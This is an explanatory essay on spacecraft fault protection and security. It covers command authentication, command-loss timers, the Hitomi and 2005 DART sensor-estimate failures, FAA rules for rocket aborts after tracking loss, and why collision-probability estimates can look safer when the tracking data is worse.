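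If one flipped bit changes the stored counter value from 5,000 to 6,024, the spacecraft refuses the next 1,024 genuine commands as replays. If a different bit flips and the value drops to 904, the spacecraft refuses genuine commands because their numbers are too far ahead, and it would accept a recording of command 950.

Designers can make such errors rare by storing three copies of the key and counter and having the software take the majority value and rewrite any copy that disagrees. They can protect the authentication setting by having the software treat only one eight-bit pattern as "off", so that every other value keeps the check on. If the pattern for "on" differs from it in all eight bits, it takes eight flips to disable authentication instead of one. Leaving out the "off" setting is safer still.

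Copies of the key also help explain why a command failed authentication. If the command fails with one copy and passes with another, the first copy is probably damaged. The command is still authenticated, so the spacecraft can obey it without relaxing any rule.

### What silence means

Commands may also simply stop arriving. The spacecraft then has to work out why, often from very little evidence.

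| Cause | What the spacecraft can detect | What the ground can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Silence that begins and ends when the orbit predicts | The same |
| Jamming | A strong signal containing no valid commands | Other satellites in the area may lose contact too |
| A failed receiver | Almost no signal during a planned pass | Telemetry arrives, but commands have no effect |
| Tumbling | Rotation, if its sensors still work | A signal that fades and returns regularly |
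| A fault at the ground station | Almost no signal during a planned pass | Another station gets through |

A spacecraft cannot tell a failed receiver from a faulty ground station, because it detects the same thing in both cases. Authentication does not identify jamming or deception either. SPARTA advises operators not to treat cryptography as a detector of deceptive radio signals, and to have receivers check for abnormal signal characteristics.

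People on the ground can be just as uncertain. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, launched a probe called Odin in February 2025 and had serious trouble communicating with it. According to *1st private spacecraft to attempt to travel beyond the moon*, a news report from that week, the team thought either that Odin was healthy and the receivers on Earth were misconfigured, or that it was tumbling slowly. The company believed Odin had enough power but had no telemetry to confirm it.

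AstroForge's own review, *odin learnings*, explains why there was so little evidence. Odin's automatic start-up sequence did not switch on its transmitter's power amplifier, so the ground would receive no telemetry until a command got through. On the first pass, the ground antenna had the wrong polarisation (it was set up for radio waves oriented differently from Odin's), although the team had tested it on site. The company's own signal may also have interfered with its commands.

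Odin's predecessor, Brokkr-1, had the opposite problem. AstroForge's *An update on Missions 1 and 2* reports that the spacecraft was still sending telemetry at the last contact in May 2024, but that the company never established the command link it needed to switch on the experimental refinery on board. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that Starfish Space also lost contact with its first Otter craft after a fault in orbit, and that the companies involved and NASA judged it unrecoverable.

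The case of Odin's amplifier suggests that any halted spacecraft should switch on its transmitter by itself at set times, because a command to do so may never arrive.

### When halting is the attacker's aim

An attacker who cannot forge a command may still be able to make a spacecraft stop. If a few failed commands trigger safe mode, anyone who can reach the receiver can trigger it. If controllers need two days to bring the spacecraft back, an attacker could keep it out of service by sending a few invalid commands every two days.

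False sensor readings can have the same effect as false commands. Thummala and colleagues warn that somebody who manipulates readings can make fault protection swap to backup hardware, enter safe mode without cause or ignore a real fault. They also describe how a false full-battery reading could stop the spacecraft from recharging, so that its battery runs down.

A satellite should also keep listening after it receives bad commands, count the failures and report them. If it stopped listening after three, any stranger could lock out its owner. A bank can block a card after three wrong PINs because the customer can visit a branch, but a satellite's owner can't visit it to restore access.

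Thummala and colleagues note that fault protection already limits much of the damage an attacker could do, because it responds to effects such as a low battery whatever their cause. SPARTA recommends building intrusion detection into the fault protection system, and says that a spacecraft must not carry out a security response on its own if that response is incompatible with fault management.

Practice lags behind that advice. Industry representatives said that large parts of the industry operate without security sensors designed for use in orbit, according to a January 2025 report by the US National Space Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director, cited by Thummala and colleagues. Without such sensors, the count of failed commands may be the best evidence a spacecraft has.

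Safe mode is also a poor answer to a stolen key, because a spacecraft in safe mode still obeys valid commands, including those an attacker sends with that key. A narrower response, authority contraction applied to the people on the ground, would work better. After, say, 20 failed commands in one pass, the spacecraft could refuse any order to fire thrusters, change keys or load software unless it also carried an authentication tag from a second key, which the operator keeps somewhere else. Everything else would continue, including avoidance burns already loaded. An attacker could trigger this restriction too, but that would only briefly delay the operator's most dangerous commands.

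### Command-loss timers

A command-loss timer can help a spacecraft regain contact when it stops receiving valid commands. The timer restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the software acts as if a fault on board may be blocking commands and tries alternatives, such as the backup receiver, an antenna with a wider beam or a spare copy of the cryptographic key.

The timer must run longer than the longest silence the operator expects, or a healthy spacecraft will start switching equipment unnecessarily. Two receivers and two antennas give four combinations to search. If the spacecraft tries each for a day, so that each attempt includes several passes, a search that follows a three-day timer would finish seven days after the timer starts. The spacecraft must be able to stay powered and stable for all seven days.

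Only an authenticated command should restart the command-loss timer. If any signal could restart it, someone else's transmissions could keep a spacecraft that can't hear its operators from ever trying its backup receiver. The rule also helps when a particle damages the stored key. Genuine commands then fail authentication, so the timer runs out and the spacecraft searches its backups, eventually reaching the good copy of the key.

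A timer can both cause a communication problem and help fix it, as happened on Voyager 2 in April 1978. Controllers went a week without sending the spacecraft a command, so its timer switched it to the backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers waited about another week for the timer to select the backup again, then got through by carefully adjusting the frequency of their signal.

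Jamming can also make a timer run out. Each step the timer triggers should therefore be harmless if nothing is wrong, and reversible from the ground. Firing thrusters or relaxing authentication would be a bad step.

### Why safe mode must keep checking commands

Engineers have an understandable reason to want safe mode to accept commands without an authentication tag. If the keys are damaged, authentication locks out the only people who can help, and a mode that didn't require it would let them back in.

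If a spacecraft accepted unauthenticated commands in safe mode, an attacker could take control by forcing it into that mode. SPARTA therefore recommends that designers examine maintenance, test, recovery and contingency modes for ways to bypass authentication. Thummala and colleagues similarly require restarts to return the spacecraft to a known good cryptographic state, not an unauthenticated one.

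A separate recovery key can prevent the lockout. If each key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming unusable during the mission, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. The recovery key should be stored in memory that ordinary software cannot change and work only for the few commands needed to restore the spacecraft. Ingols and Skowyra likewise recommend that small satellites include a "root of recovery", a trusted base from which the rightful operator can regain control.

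A spacecraft short of power switches off its less important equipment, and Thummala and colleagues warn that cryptographic hardware and logging may be among the first to be shut down. Designers therefore have to include the authentication hardware in safe mode's power budget. Authentication also has to cover commands that bypass the main computer.

Controllers should take care when ending the halt if an intrusion may have caused it. Safe-mode telemetry is sparse, and Thummala and colleagues point out that operators may struggle to tell whether a spacecraft that works again can also be trusted. Before lifting the halt, controllers should at least compare the keys' checksums, the permissions and the stored command sequences with their own records, and replace any key that may have leaked.

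### Cryptography that cannot be replaced

Authentication can also weaken with age. Thummala and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft launched in 2025 with hardware for RSA-4096, a widely used type of public-key cryptography. That may be a cautious choice at launch, but advances in cryptography or quantum computing could make it unsafe during a 15-year mission. Software can change keys or algorithms only if the designers allowed for it, and nobody can replace the security chip.

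Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so satellite operators cannot tell from the announcement whether hardware already in orbit is affected.

An operator that is still designing its spacecraft can install a second algorithm based on different mathematics, along with an authenticated command to retire the first. Thummala and colleagues note drawbacks, including more code to test and more places for an attacker to look for flaws. Operators of older satellites have fewer options, but they can reduce what a forged command could do, for instance by tightening the limits that the onboard monitor enforces, which still work if the cryptography fails.

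### A spacecraft that takes no commands

AstroForge proposes to remove the problem by sending no commands to its 2027 mission, Autonomy-1. Wall reports that data would flow only from the spacecraft to Earth. The company plans to fly its autonomy system, Solo, in shadow mode first, in which the software makes decisions without controlling the spacecraft.

AstroForge's experience helps to explain the plan. Brokkr-1 could have started its refinery on a timer, and Odin could have switched on its own amplifier. Deep-space antennas are also scarce. AstroForge's *Ground Communications* explains that few commercial dishes are at least 50 feet across and many belong to national agencies, so companies have to rent antennas from various owners under complicated arrangements.

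A spacecraft without a command link cannot receive forged commands, replayed commands or commands sent with stolen ground credentials. False sensor readings could still mislead it, and somebody could still tamper with its software before launch. Without a link, engineers also cannot rescue the spacecraft if something goes wrong. TOMS-EP survived because engineers could send it new instructions after its fuel ran out, which nobody could do for Autonomy-1.

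For a new design, removing the link as a security measure would probably do more harm than good. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a fault that only the ground can fix, that half of the rescues succeed, and that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over through an authenticated link. Removing the link would then add a 5% chance of losing the mission to prevent a 0.1% chance of a takeover. Better reasons for removing it are to save the cost of the antennas and to prove that the software can manage alone.

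It also changes how AstroForge has to write its stop rules. With no controller to lift a halt, each halt needs an end condition that the software can check itself, or it will be permanent. Safe mode has to include a series of repairs to try and a way back to the mission, because the spacecraft can't wait for help.

The international Radio Regulations add a practical difficulty because they require a spacecraft to carry equipment that lets a ground command silence its transmitter immediately. One compromise would be a simple receiver that obeys only a few authenticated commands, such as restarting the computer or switching off the transmitter. An attacker who stole the key could then interrupt the mission but not steer the spacecraft, and the company would have some chance of reviving it.

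## What if the spacecraft cannot trust its own measurements?

A spacecraft that takes no commands, like the one AstroForge plans, depends entirely on its own sensors to decide when to stop. Even on a spacecraft in regular contact with the ground, the software applies every onboard rule to an estimate. A rule such as "halt 9 metres from the forbidden zone" means "halt when the calculated distance reaches 9 metres". If the calculation is wrong by 130 metres, as it was on a NASA spacecraft in 2005, the software can follow the rule while the spacecraft collides with its target.

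Software commonly produces the estimate with a Kalman filter, which combines prediction and measurement. It predicts the spacecraft's current state from the previous estimate, then corrects the prediction by part of the difference between it and the latest measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple form, the gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the predicted distance is 100 metres, the radar measures 104 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 metres. A high gain lets sensor noise into the estimate, while a low gain lets prediction errors persist. Designers also often make the software reject any measurement too far from the prediction, assuming the sensor has glitched, but this is the wrong choice when the prediction is at fault.

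### Four kinds of bad data

| Kind | Example | How the software can detect it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Sunlight blinds a camera | No reading arrives, or the sensor marks it invalid | Predict from the last good reading, allow for growing error, and back away before a deadline |
| Stale | A frozen computer keeps sending the same distance | The time stamp is old, or the values are identical to the last digit | Treat the data as missing from the moment of the last real measurement |
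| Biased | A receiver's speed reading is always wrong by the same amount | Only by comparison with a different type of sensor | Correct or stop using the faulty sensor, and keep further away if nothing can check it |
| Contradictory | A camera and a radar give different distances | The gap is larger than their known errors can explain | Consult another source, and stop approaching if that does not settle it |

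Stale data is dangerous because it can be mistaken for good data. A craft closing at 0.2 metres a second is 6 metres nearer than a 30-second-old reading indicates. The software therefore has to calculate a reading's age from when the sensor took it, because a delayed message may contain an old reading even if it has just arrived.

Biased data is harder to detect because every reading can be fresh, smooth and plausible. If a gyroscope has a constant error of 0.01 degrees a second, the calculated orientation is off by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds and 36 degrees after an hour. As with a stuck sensor, averaging and persistence checks don't filter out the error.

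The designer has to decide how large a disagreement between sensors matters. Suppose a radar's distance readings have a typical error of 0.5 metres and a camera's have 1.2. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the readings is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 metres, and a sensible limit might be three times that, or 3.9 metres. Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which. A third can identify the faulty one if it works differently from the other two, since three receivers of the same model may share a flaw. The same comparison can expose deliberately false readings, unless an attacker can falsify every source.

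### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray observatory, launched on 17 February 2016 and broke up 38 days later while its sensors were still sending mostly good data. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. The fullest account is the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency that operated the satellite.

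Hitomi calculated its orientation from two instruments. Gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning many times a second, and a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, provided slower but more dependable fixes. Every gyroscope has a small offset, or bias, so the software estimated this by comparison with the stars and subtracted it:

calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

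| Japan time, 26 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:01 to 03:22 | Hitomi turns towards a distant galaxy. Contact with its Japanese ground station ends at 03:13 |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker starts work after the Earth has blocked its view, then drops out |
| By 04:14 | The star tracker recovers, but the software rejects its readings |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | Hitomi passes over ground stations in Spain and Australia, pointing the wrong way |
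| 10:06 to 10:10 | The reaction wheels reach their limit and the software switches to thrusters |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up |

After each turn, the software reset its Kalman filter with a high gain so that observations could resume quickly. The bias estimate jumped each time until star-tracker readings brought it back to normal. On 26 March, the tracker dropped out just after the jump, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, although the real bias was about 0.3.

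Hitomi was not turning, so its gyroscopes read almost zero. Subtracting the false bias gave a rotation of about 21.7 degrees an hour in the opposite direction. The software used the reaction wheels to cancel this apparent rotation, which left the satellite turning at about 22 degrees an hour while the software calculated that it was not turning.

The star tracker could have corrected this error, but the designers had programmed the software to ignore the tracker whenever its reading differed from the calculated orientation by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error reaches one degree in 2 minutes 46 seconds, and the tracker was unavailable for up to about four minutes. When the tracker recovered, the software rejected its correct readings as faulty.

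The one-degree rule had a reasonable purpose, because star trackers occasionally produce wild readings and gyroscopes are accurate over short periods. But it had no time limit, and one degree was about 400 times the tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A wild reading might explain one disagreement that large, but not hours of consistent disagreement.

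Because of the drift, Hitomi also could not keep its wheels from spinning too fast. It shed momentum with magnetic torque rods like those on TOMS-EP, which work only if the software has the satellite's correct orientation. By the last contact, momentum had built up to 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120. When momentum passed the limit, the software stopped using the wheels and entered a safe mode that used thrusters to find the Sun.

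The thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February, when operators changed them because Hitomi had extended a long boom and its balance had shifted. A contractor's employee, doing the job for the first time and without a manual, had to copy numbers from one software tool into another and make the negative ones positive, but left them negative. A colleague asked to run a simulation did not understand that it was meant to check the new settings, and JAXA sent them without confirming that they had been checked. The error went unnoticed for nearly four weeks because the thruster safe mode was not in use.

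The thrusters sped up the rotation they were supposed to stop. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would tear off at about 150 degrees a second and the boom would fail at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. Trackers later catalogued 11 objects, including the main body.

JAXA inferred that the star tracker failed, because it had no telemetry from those minutes and could not play back the onboard recorder. It based the inference on 19 other irregularities in the trackers' behaviour since launch and on a simulation that reproduced the stuck bias. Telemetry confirmed the 21.7-degree figure, the rejected readings and the rising momentum.

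### The checks that would have saved it

Hitomi carried Sun sensors, but its fault protection did not use them in normal operation. The sensors were accurate only within 20 degrees of their centre line, while observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees away. The project team feared that needless safe modes would interrupt the science, so the software used a Sun direction calculated from its estimate of the satellite's orientation. That check could never detect an error in the estimate, because the calculated Sun direction contained the same error.

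A check based on the measured Sun direction would have halted the sequence. JAXA's example of such a check uses a Sun sensor with a wider view and a limit of 30 degrees. At 22 degrees an hour, Hitomi would have crossed that limit in about 80 minutes if the Sun started near the centre. The angle of 123 degrees in the telemetry from the last contact is consistent with that starting position. The alarm would then have come at about 05:35, four and a half hours before the thrusters fired.

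The response would also have been safer. It would have switched to the backup computer, cleared the false bias and turned Hitomi to the Sun with its wheels, which had not yet built up too much momentum. The wrong thruster settings would still have been on board for the next emergency, but operators would have had a working satellite and time to find them.

The designers considered a looser trigger at 41 degrees, the edge of the existing sensor's view. A satellite pointing normally would not have crossed that limit, so the trigger would have removed most of the concern about needless safe modes, and it would have tripped at about 06:05. They also considered an alarm for star-tracker data that had gone unused for too long. They adopted neither and decided that people on the ground would watch for the problem, but nobody properly explained to the operators what to do. Since 17 March, JAXA had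 used the overseas stations only to measure Hitomi's distance, without monitoring its telemetry, so the satellite's drift went unnoticed during three passes.

JAXA now advises its projects not to keep rejecting star-tracker data for long periods and to use measured quantities such as Sun-sensor output and solar power to judge whether a satellite is pointing correctly. A Sun check would still miss a roll about the line to the Sun, which Lewis did not measure.

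### DART and the collision avoidance that shared its error

Hitomi's software kept a bad estimate and rejected good measurements, whereas NASA's DART spacecraft repeatedly restarted its estimate from a bad measurement. DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) launched on 15 April 2005 to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. It is unrelated to the later DART mission that struck an asteroid. Like AstroForge's planned spacecraft, it could not receive commands.

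According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART calculated its position and speed from GPS and was meant to switch to a laser sensor close to the target. When the estimate and the measurements differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's speed measurement was always wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so the new estimate drifted until the software reset it again, about once every three minutes. Uncorrected, that error would shift the calculated position by 108 metres in three minutes.

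The gain should have limited the damage, but engineers had lowered it shortly before launch without properly testing the change, so the filter relied too heavily on its own estimate. Their simulations also assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly, and most of the team did not know that the software used its speed reading. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

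The false data also kept the laser sensor from measuring distance. DART's software would turn on that function only after the craft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, centred 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept giving increasingly accurate directions to MUBLCOM, so DART steered accurately towards it without an accurate measurement of the distance.

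NASA's investigators confirmed that DART's collision-avoidance software used the same navigation data as its guidance software. The avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact. At the final closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, DART would then have been about 125 metres from its target, and a deceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. But at the moment of impact, the navigation system put the target 130 metres away, with DART retreating from it at 0.3 metres per second. Those figures gave little indication that DART needed to brake harder.

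Less than four minutes after the collision, DART began its planned departure because its software calculated that the fuel was nearly gone, when about 30% remained. Ground staff had noticed the navigation trouble and the heavy fuel use but could do nothing. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service after an automatic restart.

The DART investigators recommended that future craft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensing completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also found that the failure analysis had considered the total loss of navigation equipment but not equipment that worked badly and produced biased data.

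Making the laser's distance measurement depend on reaching a set point in space was a related mistake, because the craft had to navigate correctly to get the data it needed to correct its navigation. Attempting a measurement at regular intervals, regardless of the craft's calculated position, would probably have avoided this problem.

### How long a rocket may fly without tracking data

Rocket operators have a well-developed rule for missing data, because a rocket that veers off course can reach a town within seconds. They set boundaries, called flight safety limits, that a rocket must not cross. If it crosses one, a flight safety system ends the flight, usually by destroying the rocket or cutting its thrust. If tracking fails, nobody can tell whether the rocket has crossed a limit.

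The current United States rule, section 450.108 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, requires operators to allow for the possible loss of valid data when they set flight limits (eCFR, *Safety criteria*, August 2026 text). The system must abort the flight if tracking data is invalid and further flight could violate a limit. The limits must also allow for the delay before an abort takes effect, and should avoid aborts that put the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue.

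The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, announced in March 2026 that all licensing would now fall under these rules, which replace four older sets (FAA (2026)). One of the older sets contained a more explicit version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses*. It required operators to calculate the shortest thrusting time in which a rocket could move from normal flight to a dangerous condition. The current rule leaves the method to the operator, but the one that FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) recommends is much the same:

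1. Simulate many failures that begin during normal flight.
2. Discard those in which the rocket would break up before reaching a limit.
3. For each of the rest, measure the time from the failure to the limit.
4. Group the times by when in the flight the failure began, and take the shortest in each group, rounded down to whole seconds.

When all tracking data disappears, the system starts a countdown and aborts when it reaches zero. The countdown's length depends on the moment of the flight at which the data disappears. In an invented example, simulated failures one minute after lift-off reach a limit after 21.3, 14.6 and 9.8 seconds. A fourth would reach it in 6 seconds, but the rocket breaks up first, so it is not counted. The countdown is therefore 9 seconds, which is 9.8 rounded down.

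Most data loss may be harmless, since a receiver can lose its signal for a moment while the rocket flies normally. Aborting as soon as data disappears would be simpler, but it could destroy a healthy rocket and drop debris on an area where there may be ships and aircraft. The FAA therefore advises operators to make the countdown long enough to cover 99% of the gaps they expect in an otherwise normal flight. If the calculation does not leave that much time, they should refine it, move the limits or change the mission.

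The countdown also depends on where the rocket was when the data stopped. If it had already left the range of useful trajectories, the guidance is to abort at once, unless debris would threaten a populated area. Over such an area, the operator should wait until a healthy rocket would have passed it. Once the rocket can no longer reach a limit, for example because it is in orbit, lost data should not cause an abort.

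This part of the law may soon change. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes three proposals that the FAA announced on 5 November, including one that would redefine when operators must abort. One proposal would let operators switch the abort system off and on again during certain phases, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The proposals are open for comment until 9 December, so they do not yet change the duty to act on lost data.

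### A deadline for an approach

The same reasoning gives a deadline to a spacecraft that loses sight of the satellite it is approaching. If d is the distance to the forbidden zone at the last good reading, v the closing speed, e the largest error in that speed, and t the time an abort takes, the abort must begin within:

deadline = d / (v + e) − t

A hypothetical craft is 70 metres from the zone and closing at a measured 0.05 metres a second, but that speed could be off by up to 0.02. At 0.07 metres a second, it would enter the zone after 1,000 seconds. If an abort takes 120 seconds, it must begin within 880 seconds of the last good reading. Using the measured speed alone would give a limit of 1,280 seconds, by which time the craft could have been in the zone for 280 seconds.

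| Change to the example | Earliest entry | Abort must begin within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 s | 880 s |
| The distance may also be wrong by 7 metres | 900 s | 780 s |
| The craft is closing at 0.03 metres a second | 1,400 s | 1,280 s |
| An unexpected push of 0.0001 metres a second squared towards the zone | 674 s | 554 s |

A slightly leaking thruster or ordinary orbital motion between two craft 70 metres apart could produce the push in the last row. A real design would therefore follow the FAA's method of simulating many possible paths and taking the shortest time.

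The deadline must also be longer than the gaps in measurement that occur in normal flight. If sunlight blinds the camera for ten minutes on each orbit, a deadline of 554 seconds would cause an abort every time. To avoid this, the designer could slow the approach, start the blind period further away or add a second sensor.

The abort must work without the missing data. After 880 seconds, the craft in the example could be anywhere from 8 to 44 metres from the zone, so it cannot use a manoeuvre that depends on knowing the distance. A fixed push directly away from the zone works from anywhere in that range, as long as the gyroscopes and star trackers can still point the craft correctly.

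The countdown must restart only when a reading passes an independent check. DART received new GPS data throughout its approach, so a timer that restarted with every reading would never have run out. On Hitomi, a timer could have counted from the last star-tracker reading that the software accepted. The Earth had blocked the tracker's view for 40 minutes on that orbit, so the limit would have needed to be longer, perhaps an hour. A one-hour timer would have expired at about 05:10, when Hitomi had turned about 20 degrees, nearly five hours before the thrusters fired.

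The software would then have had to choose which source to rely on. Restarting from the star tracker would have worked on Hitomi, but DART's software made the mistake of restarting from a sensor without checking it. Hitomi's Sun sensors could have resolved the disagreement, because they would have shown the Sun about 20 degrees from where the software calculated it to be.

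## When is a collision estimate too uncertain to act on?

Hitomi's Sun sensors could have exposed its error, but a satellite heading for a close approach usually cannot see the other object. Its operator has to forecast both paths from radar and telescope measurements made hours or days earlier. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, put the usual error in these forecasts at hundreds of metres, growing to kilometres more than a week ahead. The objects are often only metres across, so a forecast can rarely show whether they will collide. The operator can only estimate the probability of a collision, and that estimate can be lowest when the data is worst.

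### From position errors to a probability

Engineers call a predicted close approach a conjunction. For each one, a tracking service sends the operator both objects' estimated positions and velocities at closest approach, usually with a covariance for each object, which describes numerically how uncertain the estimate is. For example, an object's height might be accurate to 20 metres but its position along the orbit only to 400 metres.

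Two objects in low orbit typically pass each other at about 10 kilometres a second. Their paths are almost straight during the encounter, so engineers can treat it as a two-dimensional problem in the plane at right angles to the relative motion. They combine the two objects' position covariances and draw a circle whose radius R is the sum of the objects' radii. The probability of collision (Pc) is the probability that the relative position falls inside this circle.

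If the uncertainty is the same in both directions and much larger than the circle, the probability is spread almost evenly across the circle. Pc is then the circle's area multiplied by the density there:

Pc ≈ πR² × (1/2πs²) × exp(−d²/2s²) = (R²/2s²) × exp(−d²/2s²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance and s is the standard deviation of the combined error, so the error in each direction is smaller than s about two-thirds of the time. The table uses a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 200 metres.

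| Uncertainty s | R²/2s² | exp(−d²/2s²) | Pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.00034 | 7 in a million |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.14 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 141 m | 0.0025 | 0.37 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.98 | 5 in 100,000 |

The combined uncertainty, s, depends mostly on the object whose position is less well known. If an operator knows its satellite's position to 10 metres and the debris's position to 100 metres, s is √(10² + 100²), or 100.5 metres. Improving the satellite's navigation would hardly reduce it.

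### Why worse data can look safer

Many operators move a satellite when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000. Under that rule, they would not move it in the first or last row of the table. When s is 50 metres, a hit would require an error about four times the usual size, so the data is good evidence of a miss. When s is 1,000 metres, the data fits a direct hit about as well as it fits a 200-metre miss, and Pc is low only because the 10-metre circle is a tiny part of the area where the other object could be.

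Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows the cars are at opposite ends can be sure they are not side by side. Someone who knows only that both are somewhere in the car park would also guess that they are not side by side, but a quick look might prove the guess wrong.

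The peak between the two cases is easy to find. The derivative of the logarithm of Pc with respect to s is −2/s + d²/s³, which is zero when

s = d/√2

For a predicted miss of 200 metres, the calculated collision probability (Pc) peaks when the position uncertainty is 141 metres. Above that, poorer data lowers the calculated Pc, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

Pc therefore tends to follow a pattern as a conjunction approaches, which Hejduk and Snow (2024) describe in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*. Operators first learn of the conjunction seven to ten days ahead, when s is large and Pc is small. As new measurements arrive, Pc climbs to a peak and then normally drops sharply, but if the objects are going to hit, it keeps climbing towards 1. Pc therefore rises for a time in most harmless conjunctions, and a low Pc a week ahead is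 weak evidence of safety.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution results from using probability for the wrong kind of uncertainty. They imagine two satellites that are certain to collide, one of them tumbling, with a thruster its operator can barely control. A random push from the thruster would probably prevent the collision, and a stronger push would be more likely to. The greater spread makes the satellites safer because the tumbling satellite's path actually varies. Recalculating the original paths from worse data also increases the spread, but the satellites are no safer because their paths have not changed.

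Their theorem applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity. For any true value, and any belief level and probability below 100%, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method will assign at least that much belief with at least that probability.

The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution will almost always assign it little probability. Because probabilities add up to 1, the distribution will almost always assign a high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside this region.

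For most purposes this is harmless. Someone who measures a table will be almost certain that its length is not within a millionth of a millimetre of 1.2 metres, and it won't matter if that is wrong. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They matter for collisions because the set of positions that produce a hit is small compared with the uncertainty. If s is ten times the combined radius, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even when the satellites are on course to hit.

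This makes it possible to calculate how often a limit on Pc would miss a real collision. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit, and tracking errors make the predicted miss distance vary around zero. Using the approximate formula above, the share of such hits that a limit T fails to flag is

missed share = 2T(s/R)²

When Balch and colleagues wrote their paper, NASA's collision-risk team treated a Pc above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. With that limit, the formula reproduces their figures. Operators miss about 9% of direct hits when s is 10 times R, 35% when it is 20 times R, and all of them beyond about 34 times R. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, Pc cannot exceed the limit until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres, even if they are on course to collide.

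### Asking whether a collision can be ruled out

The alternative is to check whether the data rules out a collision. Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each object's estimated position that has a known chance of containing its true position, and moving the spacecraft whenever the two regions overlap. If each region extends four standard deviations, it contains the object 99.9% of the time, so both objects are inside their regions at least 99.77% of the time. An operator that always moves on an overlap would miss no more than 0.23% of real collision courses. Very few close approaches are real collision courses, so far fewer than 0.23% of close approaches would end in a collision.

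Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason for concern. Suppose the operator in the example uses a single region of three standard deviations around the combined estimate. When s is 50 metres, the region reaches 150 metres and the circle adds 10. The total of 160 metres is less than the predicted miss of 200 metres, so the operator can rule out a hit. When s is 100 or 1,000 metres, the operator cannot rule one out.

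The guarantee holds only if the covariances are realistic and the estimates are unbiased, as Balch and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that an overlap does not always call for an immediate burn. Several days before the close approach, a prudent operator would first gather more data to shrink the regions.

### What the extra caution costs

Hejduk and Snow tested how often each rule would require action, using warnings that NASA received for 28 satellites from October 2018 to December 2023. The last two columns below show their results for decisions made one day ahead. The two columns before them come from the formulas above, for a combined radius of 10 metres. The middle rule is a compromise in which the operator replaces a diluted estimate with the highest Pc that any uncertainty could give for that miss distance.

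| Rule | Direct hits flagged if s = 100 m | Direct hits flagged if s = 1 km | Alerts per satellite per year, 600–800 km | Alerts per satellite per year, 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pc above 1 in 10,000 | 98% | None | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| The same, with peak Pc for diluted estimates | 98% | 17% | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| Three-standard-deviation region reaches the other object | 99% | 99% | 78 | 247 |

The overlap rule flags nearly every direct hit, but it would interrupt a low satellite about five times a week. Hejduk and Snow say that operators would not, and perhaps could not, accept this. Waiting for better data would not solve the problem. In the higher band, the overlap rule gave 90 alerts a year three days ahead and 75 half a day ahead. In the lower band, where atmospheric drag makes forecasts harder, the number rose slightly.

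The peak-Pc rule is practical, as Hejduk and Snow concede, but it provides less protection than it seems to. The peak equals R²/(2.718d²), where R is the combined radius and d is the predicted miss. With a combined radius of 10 metres, the peak cannot exceed 1 in 10,000 if the predicted miss is more than about 600 metres. When s, the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction, is a kilometre, the predicted miss for a real direct hit is beyond 600 metres five times out of six, so the peak usually stays below 1 in 10,000 even when the objects are going to collide.

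NASA's team defends Pc partly by defending its default assumption that the objects will miss unless there is good evidence of a possible hit. Other statisticians assume a collision and require evidence of a miss. Hejduk and colleagues reply that a burn interrupts the satellite's work and carries its own dangers, such as a thruster sticking open. They also ask how an operator could design a safe burn from data it does not trust.

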